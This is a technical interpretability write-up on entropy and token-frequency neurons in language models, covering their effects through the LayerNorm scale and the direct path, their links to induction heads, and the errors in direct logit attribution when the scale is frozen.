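Stolfo and colleagues examined neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small most closely. They clipped its activation at the mean and compared the loss on each token before and after. The intact neuron slightly increased the loss on tokens the model predicted correctly, but it prevented very high losses where the model was confidently wrong. In one passage of web text, the model assigns a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", as in mesotherapy, but a different token follows. The neuron's activation reduces the resulting loss.

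The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B, 31.3228, has a similar effect. Clipping it lowered the entropy, raised the loss on incorrect predictions and reduced the loss on correct ones.

Reducing the model's confidence raises the loss slightly when its top prediction is correct and lowers it much more when that prediction is wrong. Suppose only two tokens have any real chance of coming next, and one's logit is 6 higher than the other's. The model gives the likelier token a probability of 99.75%, so the loss is 0.002 if that token is correct and 6.002 if it is not. If a neuron raises the LayerNorm scale by 25%, the gap between the logits shrinks to 4.8, and the two losses become 0.008 and 4.808.

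So the neuron raises the loss by 0.006 each time the favourite is correct and lowers it by 1.194 each time the favourite is wrong. On average, it lowers the loss if the favourite is wrong more than about once in 210 cases. The model's original probability implied one error in about 400, so the neuron helps only if the model would otherwise be overconfident. In this example, the model must be wrong nearly twice as often as it predicts.

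Any increase in the scale gives the same pattern of small increases and large reductions in loss, and so does a constant temperature applied at every position. The pattern is therefore not evidence that the neuron responds to signs of a likely mistake. Showing that would require finding higher activations before confident mistakes than before equally confident correct predictions. It would also help to compare the neuron with a constant temperature that produces the same average entropy. If the model has a lower loss with the neuron, it matters when the neuron fires.

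Another way to study these neurons is to compare a base model with a version trained further to follow instructions, since this post-training changes how confident the model's predictions are. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) identifies entropy neurons as the 10 with the lowest LogitVar among the quarter of final-layer neurons with the largest output weights. Base and post-trained models shared most of these neurons, with similar ratios of weight norm to LogitVar. The paper concludes that entropy neurons cannot explain the differences in confidence, but comparing weights alone is not enough to show this. A neuron with the same output weights can have a different effect if post-training changes how strongly it fires or on which text.

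### Repeated text

Names, phrases and whole passages often recur in a text, and transformers have attention heads that exploit this. When the current token has appeared before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and promotes it as the next token. This can make predictions very confident, so repeated text is a good place to look for neurons that reduce confidence.

Stolfo and colleagues duplicated 100-token passages from the C4 corpus to make 200-token inputs. (They report using 100 inputs in the main text and 500 in an appendix.) GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy fell substantially in the second copy, and the average activation of four of the six selected entropy neurons changed markedly. In both GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B, entropy neurons were among the final-layer neurons whose activations changed most.

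They then clipped individual neurons during the second copy, using the average activation from the first copy as the limit. Clipping neuron 11.2378 reduced the entropy by up to 70%. Repetition had already made the entropy low, so even a 70% reduction may be a modest drop in nats.

Clipping 11.584 or 11.2123 slightly increased the entropy, so these two neurons had made the model more confident. They could do this through the LayerNorm scale if their output partly cancels something already in the residual stream, possibly the output of 11.2378. They might also act through the direct path. Measuring the scale with and without each neuron would help to distinguish these explanations.

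In an exact duplicate, the copied token is always correct, so once the model has detected the repetition, any reduction in confidence only raises the loss. The duplicated passages therefore show that the neuron responds to repetition, but testing whether that response is useful requires text in which a repetition can break off.

Stolfo and colleagues also selected 1,000 passages from C4 that naturally contain a repeated run of six tokens. In these passages, the changes in activation were smaller, and clipping neuron 11.2378 reduced the entropy by up to 20%. Another neuron, 11.2870, fires strongly only on the first few tokens of a repetition and raises the entropy there. This could be useful because the start of a repetition is ambiguous, as when a second "Mr." appears after "Mr. Smith" and the next name may or may not be Smith.

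#### Which attention heads drive the neurons

To test whether induction heads cause the rise in activation, Stolfo and colleagues switched them off by forcing each one to attend only to the first token. Work on attention sinks showed that heads often do this anyway when they have nothing to copy, so the intervention puts a head into a fairly natural inactive state. The team tested the three strongest induction heads in GPT-2 Small: L5H1 (head 1 in layer 5), L5H5 and L6H9. For comparison, they used six other heads from the same layers that also attend mostly to the first token but show little induction behaviour.

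Switching off L5H1 lowered the average activation of neuron 11.2378 in the second copy from about 9 to about 4. Switching off L5H5 or L6H9 alone made little difference, but switching off either one together with L5H1 lowered the activation further, almost to its level in the first copy. Switching off the comparison heads had little effect.

Induction heads had a significant effect on five of the six entropy neurons. L5H1 raises the activation of neuron 11.2870 on the first few tokens of the repetition and lowers it afterwards. Earlier research found that this head specializes in long repetitions, which may explain why 11.2870 fires only at the start.

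An induction head's output contains information about the token it copies, but it could also contain a general signal that text is repeating. To separate the two, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over the second copy of the text, which keeps a general signal and removes most of what is specific to one token. Averaging L5H1's output lowered the activation of neuron 11.2378 only from about 9 to about 8, so most of the head's influence on the neuron seems to come from the general signal.

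But that signal alone is not enough. Adding the same average output in the first copy, where nothing repeats, hardly raised the activations. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that later components combine it with a signal from heads that detect duplicate tokens, and that the neurons respond only when both signals are present.

Other evidence also suggests that the induction heads affect entropy neurons through intermediate components. For every entropy neuron except 11.2870, the heads contributed little directly to the change in activation, and their direct contribution often reduced an activation that rose overall. The MLPs in layers 8 to 10 and one attention head in the final layer contributed much more. The full route from induction heads to entropy neurons is still unknown, but in interventions, switching off the heads lowers the neuron's activation, and lowering the neuron's activation reduces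 the entropy.

#### A test with retrieved documents

In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) looked for the same connection in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers a question using documents supplied with the question. They studied instruction-following models with 4 to 13 billion parameters and selected entropy neurons by low LogitVar alone.

On a dataset of questions about given passages, ablating the five strongest induction heads usually reduced the activations of the selected neurons in all three models tested, while ablating five random heads typically made almost no difference. In a separate test, ablating 30 of the selected neurons lowered the entropy, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer had almost no effect. The connection between induction heads and these neurons therefore seems to hold outside artificial repetitions. But the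 selection by LogitVar and the random control both ignore the size of the output weights, and the experiment doesn't freeze the LayerNorm scale, so it doesn't show whether the neurons act through that scale or directly on the logits.

Ablating the induction heads also raised the entropy of correct answers that relied heavily on them, so the heads must lower entropy overall, even though they excite neurons that raise it. Kuleshova and colleagues argue that exciting these neurons helps explain why entropy is a poor detector of hallucinations when a model answers from documents, because correct answers copied from the text can look more uncertain than they should.

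Their remedy is to multiply the entropy by a measure of how inactive the induction heads are. The resulting score matched or beat the best alternative in most of their tests. This does not confirm the explanation, because inactive induction heads alone predict hallucinations to some extent, so the combined score could improve even if entropy neurons did not contribute to the problem. A more direct test would be to ablate the neurons and check whether entropy then detects hallucinations better.

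### Conflicts between context and memory

If entropy neurons counteract the confidence that comes from copying, they might also affect whether a model copies at all. Tighidet and colleagues tested this with prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". Answering "Italy" counts as following the context, answering "France" counts as using stored knowledge, and any other answer counts as neither. For each fact, the researchers chose three false answers to use in the prompts. The model gave each of these a very low probability, so it could not have learned them in training.

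They mean-ablated all the selected entropy neurons at once, 12 of them in the case of Phi-1.5, and recorded how the answers changed. They used three measures:

- The global transition score is the percentage of all prompts whose answer moves to a different category.
- The conversion ratio takes the prompts that were outside a category and gives the percentage that move into it.
- The transition score takes the prompts in one category and gives the percentage that move to another particular category.

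The control experiment repeated the ablation with 100 random sets of other neurons, each as large as the set of entropy neurons. The table shows the transitions into copying from the context, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

| Model | From neither to context | From stored knowledge to context | All prompts that changed category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) | 0.3% |
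| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) | 0.1% |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) | 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) | 0.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) | 0.5% |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. In four of the five models, answers that had matched neither the context nor the model's stored knowledge switched to the context more often when entropy neurons were ablated than when random neurons were. They also describe the neurons as favouring stored knowledge over context, but the evidence for this is weak. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3-8B, ablating entropy neurons switched fewer answers from stored knowledge to the context than ablating random neurons did. In Mistral-7B, it switched more of these answers, but none of those that had matched neither.

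The global transition score was higher than those of about 98 or 99 of the 100 random sets in GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B. The results are less convincing for the other two models, where it was higher than those of only 91% of the sets in Mistral-7B and 92.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

The largest figure, 6.2% for Llama-3-8B, also applies to few prompts. About 0.5% of all the model's answers changed category, compared with more than 9% of those in the "neither" category. Allowing for rounding, that category contained at most about 2% of the prompts, so the 6.2% represents at most slightly more than one prompt in a thousand.

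#### Can rescaling change a greedy answer?

Tighidet and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the token with the highest logit. If the model has no output bias, a neuron's effect through the scale never changes the tokens' ranking, so it cannot change the first token of a greedy answer. It cannot change later tokens either, because a final-layer neuron can affect later positions only through the tokens that the model outputs.

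Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B use RMSNorm without a bias, so the experiment cannot detect the scale path in these two models. Apart from rounding errors, every switch must come from the selected neurons' effect through the direct path, and freezing the scale during the ablation would give the same answers.

Even a weak direct path can change the top token in a few cases. If the two leading tokens have logits of 10.00 and 9.98, a relative push of 0.03 is enough to reverse them. Xu found that in some models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the bottom singular directions often distinguish the most likely tokens. Llama-3-8B probably has a smooth spectrum like that of Llama-3.1-8B. A neuron that writes mainly into those directions could have a small effect on most logits and still change which token ranks first when the top two are close.

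A more extreme intervention in the same paper supports this. When Tighidet and colleagues set the neurons in Llama-3-8B to three standard deviations above their mean activations, or to the highest observed value if that was lower, 99.5% of the answers changed category. Without a bias, no change in the scale could have caused this, so the neurons' direct effect must be substantial when their activations are high enough.

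GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Phi-1.5 use LayerNorm with a bias, so rescaling can change their greedy answers. In GPT-2 Small, the bias favours common words. If ablating entropy neurons lowers the scale, the residual stream gains weight relative to the bias, and a specific word from the context could overtake a common one. This might explain some of GPT-2's switches from "neither" to "context". Repeating the ablation with the scale frozen would show how many of these switches remain.

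A better measure of copying would be the probability of the context answer, rather than the top token alone. The scale path can change that probability in all five models. It can also change the answers when a model samples its output at random, as chatbots usually do.

### Token frequency neurons

A neuron can also change confidence through the direct path. When a model has little basis for predicting the next token, a sensible fallback is to predict each token in proportion to its overall frequency. Stolfo and colleagues found signs of this in Pythia 410M, where they could count the tokens because the training text is public. The model's predictions tended to be closer to the overall token frequencies when their entropy was higher.

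This led them to look for token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Let $f_t$ be the frequency of token $t$, and let $\mathbf{v}$ be the vector of all the values $\ln f_t$ with their mean subtracted. To test a neuron, they mean-ablated it, which changed the logits from $\mathbf{z}$ to $\mathbf{z}'$, and then restored the original component along $\mathbf{v}$:

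$$\tilde{\mathbf{z}} = \mathbf{z}' + \frac{(\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{z}')\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^2}\,\mathbf{v}$$

If the loss now changes much less than with the plain ablation, the neuron acts largely through the frequency direction $\mathbf{v}$. The test does not show how the neuron changes the logits' component along $\mathbf{v}$, because rescaling the logits also changes that component. The direct path explains the effect only if the neuron's output weights themselves push the logits along $\mathbf{v}$.

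Some neurons in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small acted substantially through this direction. In Pythia 1B, ablating them changed the KL divergence between the token frequencies and the model's predictions about as much as ablating entropy neurons did. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the entropy neurons changed this divergence much more. The output bias may be part of the reason, since it makes common words more likely and a larger scale gives it more weight.

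#### Why neuron 23.417 suppresses common tokens

Neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M makes the model less confident and brings its predictions closer to the token frequencies. Its output weights point opposite to the frequency direction, so it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model tends to predict common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, and that the neuron corrects this.

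For example, suppose three tokens have overall frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. A neuron that subtracts half of $\ln f_t$ from each logit changes the probabilities to 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The KL divergence from the frequencies falls from 0.34 to 0.17, and the entropy rises from 0.22 to 0.37.

More generally, suppose a neuron adds $\alpha\ln f_t$ to each logit. The derivatives of the KL divergence and the entropy are then

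$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_p[\ln f] - \mathbb{E}_f[\ln f], \qquad \frac{dH}{d\alpha} = -\mathrm{Cov}_p(\ln p,\ \ln f)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_p$ averages over the model's prediction and $\mathbb{E}_f$ over the token frequencies. For neuron 23.417, $\alpha$ is negative. A small push of this kind brings the prediction closer to the token frequencies if the tokens it favours are more common than average. It raises the entropy if the likelier tokens in the prediction also tend to be the more common ones.

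The first derivative suggests another explanation for the neuron's sign. Even if a model predicts common tokens at the right rate overall, it will favour them at some positions and rare tokens at others. If the neuron fires mainly where the model favours common tokens, it will bring those predictions closer to the token frequencies without correcting any general bias. Stolfo and colleagues' evidence for the neuron covers only positions where the model's top token was correct. Common words are probably overrepresented there because they are easier to predict. Comparing the model's average prediction over all positions with the token frequencies would show whether a general bias exists.

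The second derivative may explain a puzzling result from repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave Pythia 410M the same kind of duplicated passages and clipped six token frequency neurons. For three of them, including 23.417, clipping raised the entropy, so these neurons had made the model more confident in repeated text. Clipping 23.417 also raised the loss somewhat on easy-to-predict tokens and reduced it on difficult ones, the opposite of the effect of clipping 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small.

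The difference might come from the tokens that the model copies. In ordinary text, a confident prediction is often a common word, so suppressing common words makes the prediction less certain. In a repeated passage, the model can be confident about a rare word, such as a surname. Suppressing common words then makes the alternatives less likely and the prediction more certain. In a model without an output bias, the effect of the scale path cannot reverse in this way, because a larger scale never lowers the entropy.

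#### Neurons that matter for rare tokens

Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, followed up this work by looking for neurons that affect rare tokens. They mean-ablated final-layer neurons in Pythia models on about 25,000 tokens of web text and considered only correctly spelled English words in the less frequent half of the vocabulary. In Pythia-410M, about 1.7% of the neurons had a much larger effect on the loss than the rest. This group emerged gradually during training, and its influence grew larger than the trend among the other influential neurons would predict.

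Liu and colleagues call these rare token neurons, but the name may imply more specialization than their experiment shows. Rare words often have a high loss, which any neuron that changes the model's confidence can change considerably. Some of these neurons could therefore be entropy neurons that affect common words too. Measuring their effects on frequent tokens would show whether they specialize in rare ones, and freezing the scale would show how much of their effect comes from the direct path.

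## Why the share differs between models

Entropy neurons occur in several model families, but they depend on normalization more in some than in others. Stolfo and colleagues estimate that LayerNorm accounts for about 80% of the strongest entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B. They suspect that architecture and training settings explain the gap, but they tested this only with the dropout comparison in Pythia 160M.

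### The measurements

The table lists the estimates for each model, the number of 256-token passages they are based on, and three features of the model's design. A model with tied embeddings uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens.

| Model | LayerNorm share | Tokens | Final normalization | MLP | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | about 80% | 25,600 | LayerNorm | plain | tied |
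| LLaMA2 7B | about 80% | 7,680 | RMSNorm | gated | separate |
| Phi-2 | about 80% | 12,800 | LayerNorm | plain | separate |
| Pythia 410M | 30–40% | 25,600 | LayerNorm | plain | separate |
| Pythia 1B | 30–40% | not stated | LayerNorm | plain | separate |
| Gemma 2B | 30–40% | 7,680 | RMSNorm | gated | tied |

None of these features separates the high shares from the low ones. Phi-2 and the Pythia models have all three in common, and they all run each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, yet their shares differ by a factor of about two. Six models are too few to rule much out, but this comparison suggests that training is a likelier explanation than architecture.

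The estimates are rough, and Stolfo and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals for them. But LLaMA2 7B and Gemma 2B had equally small samples and were at opposite ends of the range, so sample size alone probably does not explain the gap.

A stronger direct path also lowers the share, so the low share in Pythia and Gemma 2B doesn't necessarily mean that their neurons change the scale less.

### Why the length of the write matters

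When a neuron writes a small vector orthogonal to the residual stream, the scale changes only at second order, so doubling the vector's length doubles the effect through the direct path but quadruples the change in scale. The LayerNorm share could therefore differ between two models whose null spaces are equally deep and whose neurons point into them equally well, if one model's neurons write longer vectors relative to the stream.

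A design choice can affect the share by changing how strongly the unembedding responds to the direction the neuron writes to, how large the neuron's output is, or how large the residual stream's component along that direction already is.

### Large output weights are not a general marker

Entropy neurons in GPT-2 have unusually large output weights, but the neurons that Tighidet and colleagues selected in Llama-3-8B have smaller output weights than the rest of the layer. The next table gives the size of the null space they used in each model and the proportion of final-layer neurons they selected. The counts in the last column are calculated from the other figures.

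| Model | Final-layer neurons | Null-space dimensions | Selected, per thousand | Number selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3,072 | 40 | 2 | 6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14,336 | 96 | 0.7 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 14,336 | 96 | 1 | 14 or 15 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,192 | 48 | 1.1 | 9 |
| Phi-1.5 | 8,192 | 48 | 1.5 | 12 |

The paper's main text describes the 12 neurons in Phi-1.5 as 1.5% of the layer. The correct figure is 0.15%, since 1.5% would be 123 neurons.

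The finding about Llama-3-8B is therefore based on about ten neurons. Tighidet and colleagues also did not measure the LayerNorm share, so these neurons may not be entropy neurons in the sense of acting mainly through the scale.

Even so, there is a good algebraic reason not to rely on the output weights alone. Llama-3-8B has a gated MLP, in which a neuron writes

$$\phi(\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,(\mathbf{w}_{\text{up}}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$$

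Halving $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ and doubling $\mathbf{w}_{\text{up}}$ leaves this product unchanged. The length of $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ therefore depends partly on how training happened to split the scale between the two vectors. In GPT-2 the trade-off is only approximate, because the input weights act through the nonlinear function $\phi$.

The selected neurons in Llama-3-8B can probably add long vectors to the residual stream despite their small weights. When Tighidet and colleagues fixed them at very high activations, almost all of the model's answers changed category, compared with 7.8% in GPT-2 and between 1.0% and 2.3% in the other three models. Dividing the typical length of what a neuron adds, $|n_i - \bar n_i|\,\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}\|$, by the length of the residual stream would give a better marker than the weight norm.

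The choice of marker affects other results. If Llama-3.1-8B resembles Llama-3-8B, the weight-norm filter in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* probably discards most of the neurons that Tighidet and colleagues would have chosen.

### Weight decay

In a gated MLP, if the product of the lengths of a neuron's $\mathbf{w}_{\text{up}}$ and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ is fixed, the weight decay penalty is lowest when the two lengths are equal. Weight decay therefore works against neurons with large output weights and small input weights.

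Weight decay could also weaken the direct path. When applied to the unembedding, it shrinks the matrix slightly at every step, and training restores only the directions that help prediction. The other directions should fade towards a null space, so the LayerNorm share should rise for neurons that write to them. This argument is inferred from the algebra. Testing it would take models that differ only in their weight decay, which none of the studies here compares.

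### RMSNorm in place of LayerNorm

RMSNorm keeps the all-ones direction, which LayerNorm removes. If the unembedding maps that direction to almost no change in the logits, a neuron can write to it as one more null direction, but one direction out of 4,096 in LLaMA2 7B is unlikely to matter much.

The missing bias may matter more. In a model with a bias, such as GPT-2 Small, the scale path also shifts the bias's relative weight, and this shift can add to the change in loss or offset it.

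These effects are inferred. The measured shares provide no evidence that the type of normalization is decisive, since LLaMA2 7B and Gemma 2B both use RMSNorm and their shares differ by about as much as those of any two models in the table. Stolfo and colleagues point out that their procedure works the same way for LayerNorm and RMSNorm.

### A second normalization on the MLP's output

Some newer models also normalize the output of each attention or MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream. Gemma 2 applies RMSNorm to both the input and the output of every such layer (*Gemma 2* technical report, 2024). *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists OLMo 2 as another example, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) adds Gemma 3.

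Gemma 2B (not to be confused with the 2B version of Gemma 2) belongs to the first Gemma generation, which lacks this output normalization. The normalization therefore cannot explain Gemma 2B's low share.

For a model that does have it, the algebra changes a good deal. Let $\mathbf{m} = \sum_j n_j\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^{(j)}$ be the MLP's raw output, without any bias. What reaches the residual stream is

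$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{g}\odot\frac{\mathbf{m}}{s(\mathbf{m})}$$

where $s(\mathbf{m})$ is the root mean square of $\mathbf{m}$ and $\mathbf{g}$ is a learned gain. Neuron $i$ now writes along $\mathbf{g}\odot\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$, so rho and LogitVar must use that vector. The size of its write depends on every other neuron in the layer. The whole MLP output can never be longer than $\sqrt{d}$ times the largest gain, however strongly one neuron fires.

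In the three-token model, suppose the stream is $4\mathbf{e}_1$ before the last MLP, the MLP's raw output is $\mathbf{e}_2$, and all gains are one. The output normalization stretches $\mathbf{e}_2$ to length 2, so the final stream is again $4\mathbf{e}_1 + 2\mathbf{e}_2$, with a scale of 2.24.

Now a neuron adds $\sqrt3\,\mathbf{e}_3$ to the raw output. The raw output then has length 2 and needs no rescaling, so the final stream is $4\mathbf{e}_1 + \mathbf{e}_2 + \sqrt3\,\mathbf{e}_3$. Its squared length is still 20 and the scale is still 2.24, but B's logit has fallen from 1.79 to 0.89, its probability from 0.14 to 0.06, and the entropy from 0.51 to 0.35. This neuron has a rho of 1 and a LayerNorm share of 0 because it acts by shrinking the rest of the MLP's output, which freezing the final scale does not prevent.

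Kim and colleagues measured a related effect on the residual stream by training models of up to 3.2 billion parameters with and without output normalization. As training went on, the variance of the stream came to grow exponentially with depth in the models without output normalization, but closer to linearly in the models with it. When growth is linear, the last layer of a deep model adds only a small share of the final variance. For example, the 2B version of Gemma 2 has 26 layers, each with two normalized outputs, for a total of 52. If all 52 had equal variance and were orthogonal, the last MLP would supply about 2% of the final squared length, and deleting its entire output would lower the scale by only 1%. Learned gains can make the last layer's output much larger than that, so these figures are an illustration, not an estimate for Gemma 2.

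Sun and colleagues froze the scale for one sparse-autoencoder feature and showed that the scale path does exist in this model. But that feature is a direction in the residual stream, and several layers may contribute to it.

### Capped logits

Gemma 2 also replaces each final logit $z$ with $30\tanh(z/30)$, which keeps it between −30 and 30. This cap does not change the ranking of the tokens, so rescaling alone still cannot change a greedy answer. The cap does change how both paths affect confidence.

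If two competing tokens have raw logits of 20 and 18, the cap turns these into 17.5 and 16.1, a gap of 1.37. If a neuron then raises the scale by 25%, the raw gap shrinks by 20%, but the capped gap shrinks by only 9%, to 1.25. For close competitors with raw logits above about 23, a small increase in the scale even widens the capped gap, because the logits move back to a steeper part of the curve.

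Capping the logits also gives a uniform push a direct effect on the output. Adding 5 to both raw logits leaves their difference at 2 but reduces the gap after capping from 1.37 to 1.12. A neuron with low LogitVar that pushes all logits up together could therefore make the model less confident even with the LayerNorm scale frozen, which would lower its LayerNorm share. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) makes the general point that adding the same amount to every logit can change the output of a model that caps its logits. Centring the unembedding therefore no longer preserves such a model's output exactly.

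Those consequences for neurons are inferred, but two experiments measured the cap's effects in other settings. In the same paper's training runs, modelled on Gemma 3 1B, the cap prevented the late growth in raw logits that otherwise occurred with AdamW, a standard optimizer. This may keep logits out of the range where the cap bends them most. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) ran Gemma 2 with and without its cap while replacing hidden states from one prompt with those from another. The cap accounted for most of the difference between Gemma 2 and other models in how well a first-order approximation described the effects of these replacements. The original Gemma 2B has no cap, so the cap cannot explain its low share either.

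### Tied embeddings

With tied embeddings, if the output rows hardly differ along a direction, the input vectors hardly differ along it either, provided the final gain is not what makes the output differences small. The residual stream then starts with almost no information about the token in that direction. Unless earlier layers write there, the stream's component in that direction stays small, and an entropy neuron can change the scale only at second order. However, tied embeddings must also distinguish input tokens, which may discourage a null space from forming at all. The algebra does not determine which tendency is stronger.

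The best available comparison of tied and separate embeddings is indirect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) notes that Qwen3-1.7B has tied embeddings, while Qwen3-8B has separate ones. Xu replaced the content of the bottom 5% of singular directions in both models. This changed the prediction 4.1 times as much as random changes of equal length did in the smaller model, and 3.5 times as much in the larger. Tying thus made no obvious difference to the direct path, although the models also differ in size.

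### Models from 2025 and 2026

Published measurements of the LayerNorm share appear to cover only models with up to 7 billion parameters, released by early 2024. Work that selects entropy neurons by their weights extends to Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, also from 2024. Kuleshova and colleagues ablated such neurons in models with up to 13 billion parameters but did not freeze the scale.

Xu's experiments on the Qwen3 models, released in 2025, come closest to filling this gap, although they test the whole bottom band rather than single neurons. Xu compared the band's effect with that of random changes, both with the normalization scale fixed and with it recomputed. The tests covered base and instruction-tuned models, on web text and code. Recomputing the scale raised the band's effect on the prediction, relative to that of random changes, by 0 to 21%, so most of that effect runs through the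 direct path.

The few near-zero directions in the Qwen3 models do look suitable for entropy neurons. In Qwen3-8B, they are two of the bottom band's 205 directions but hold 43% of its variation across texts, measured by squared length. In Qwen3-1.7B, three of 102 directions hold 38%. Some components of these models must therefore write substantial text-dependent content to directions that the unembedding barely reads. Nobody has yet reported whether these components include final-layer neurons.

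## Errors from treating the scale as a constant

In the measurements above, researchers compared a run with a frozen scale to one in which the scale could change. Many other interpretability methods freeze the scale for convenience, since this makes everything after the last layer linear. They don't include the comparison run, so they cannot detect a neuron's effect through the scale.

### How direct logit attribution works

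Direct logit attribution (DLA) divides the logits of a single run among the components that wrote to the residual stream. It takes three steps.

1. Run the model and store each component's output $\mathbf{c}_j$ at the position of interest, along with the final scale $\sigma$.
2. Divide every output by that stored scale.
3. Multiply the result by $W_U$, which gives the component's credit for each token's logit.

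Since the residual stream is the sum of these outputs, the credits add up to the logits, apart from the bias:

$$\sum_j \frac{W_U\,\mathbf{c}_j}{\sigma} = \frac{W_U\,\mathbf{x}}{\sigma} = \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{b}$$

The scale is stored because normalizing each output separately would make them all the same length. A weak contribution would then get as much credit as a strong one, and the credits would no longer add up to the total.

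As a breakdown of the logits in one run, DLA is exact. It becomes an approximation when someone reads a component's credit as the amount the logits would lose without that component. Suppose removing $\mathbf{c}$ changes the scale to $\sigma'$. The true difference, which Baroni and colleagues call the direct effect (DE), then departs from the credit by

$$\mathrm{DE}(\mathbf{c}) - \mathrm{DLA}(\mathbf{c}) = \left(1 - \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\right)\frac{W_U(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{c})}{\sigma}$$

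The error is a fraction of what all the other components contribute, so it can be large even when the component's own contribution is small.

An entropy neuron is the extreme case. Suppose three components in the three-token model write $4\mathbf{e}_1$, $2\mathbf{e}_2$ and $6\mathbf{e}_3$, and the third is an entropy neuron. C's logit is always zero, so the figures below are also effects on A's and B's leads over C.

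| Component | A's logit: credit | A's logit: true difference | B's logit: credit | B's logit: true difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4\mathbf{e}_1$ | 2.14 | 2.14 | 0 | −0.20 |
| $2\mathbf{e}_2$ | 0 | −0.08 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| $6\mathbf{e}_3$ (entropy neuron) | 0 | −1.44 | 0 | −0.72 |
| Sum | 2.14 | 0.62 | 1.07 | 0.15 |

The neuron gets no credit, although it lowers A's logit by 1.44. That reduction is counted in the credit for the component that writes $4\mathbf{e}_1$, which would get 3.58 if the neuron were inactive. Crediting each component with the true difference it makes would correct the neuron's entry, but the credits for A would then add up to 0.62, while its logit is 2.14.

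In a real model, an entropy neuron's direct logit attribution (DLA) is small but not zero. For the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, freezing the scale removes about 80% of their average effect on the loss (their LayerNorm share). A search that ranks neurons by DLA would probably miss them.

### The measured error in GPT-2 Small

Baroni and colleagues measured how far DLA departs from the true difference in the correct next token's logit for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. They used 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, and divided the mean absolute error by the mean absolute true difference.

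The error was 49% of the true effect (95% interval 30% to 66%). In a copy of the model with ordinary fine-tuning, it was 58% (39% to 75%). The two intervals overlap so much that fine-tuning may not have changed the error. In a third version with LayerNorm removed, the error was exactly 0%. This result is mainly a check on the code, because the two formulas are identical when the scale is constant.

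The sample contains about half a million positions, so the wide intervals probably reflect differences between heads.

Two details may have raised the figure. Subtracting a head's whole output is zero ablation, which tends to change the scale more than other ablations do. The published formulas also use the correct token's logit without centring it. If the measurement did the same, it would count a change in scale that shifted every logit equally as an error, even though such a shift does not affect the probabilities.

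For a final-layer neuron, this true difference equals the full effect of zero-ablating the neuron, measured in logits, so it corresponds to the total effect rather than the frozen-scale effect. By the same measure, DLA's error for an ideal entropy neuron would be 100%, because DLA assigns it zero credit.

### Self-repair through the scale

The same error appears as self-repair in Rushing and Nanda's ablations, where the correct token's logit often fell by less than the amount credited to the ablated head. This happened even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later attention head or MLP could compensate.

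Suppose the correct token leads its main rival by 10 logits, and one head contributes 1 of them. If removing the head lowers the scale by about 2%, the remaining lead of 9 grows to 9.18, so the lead falls by 0.82 instead of 1. If the scale falls by about 5%, as can happen when zero-ablating a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, the lead falls by only 0.53.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that the scale falls because a head that strongly promotes the correct token usually does so when other components promote it too. The head's output therefore points partly in the same direction as the residual stream, and removing it shortens the stream. The replacement output comes from an unrelated text, so it is unlikely to point the same way and restore the length.

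To estimate how much of the self-repair comes from LayerNorm, they subtracted the changes in the credits of all later heads and MLPs from the total self-repair. They computed every credit with the original scale, so the remainder is the effect of the changed scale. The figure given earlier, about 30% of a head's credit, comes from dividing this remainder by the head's credit on each token, capping each ratio between 0 and 100%, and averaging over the 2% of tokens where that credit was highest.

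Because of the cap, very different data can produce this figure. For example, four tokens with ratios of −200%, 10%, 20% and 100% have a plain average of −17.5% and a capped average of 32.5%. Ratios of −50%, 10%, 20% and 400% give the same capped average, but a plain average of 95%. The figure therefore doesn't determine even the sign of the average effect. The choice of tokens probably raises the figure, because components should agree most where a head's credit is high.

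Rushing and Nanda's 30% is a fraction of the credit, while the 49% from Baroni and colleagues is a fraction of the true difference. If LayerNorm repairs 30% of a credit of 1, the true difference is 0.7, and the error of 0.3 is 43% of that. The two results are therefore similar in size, though they came from different models, tokens and ablations.

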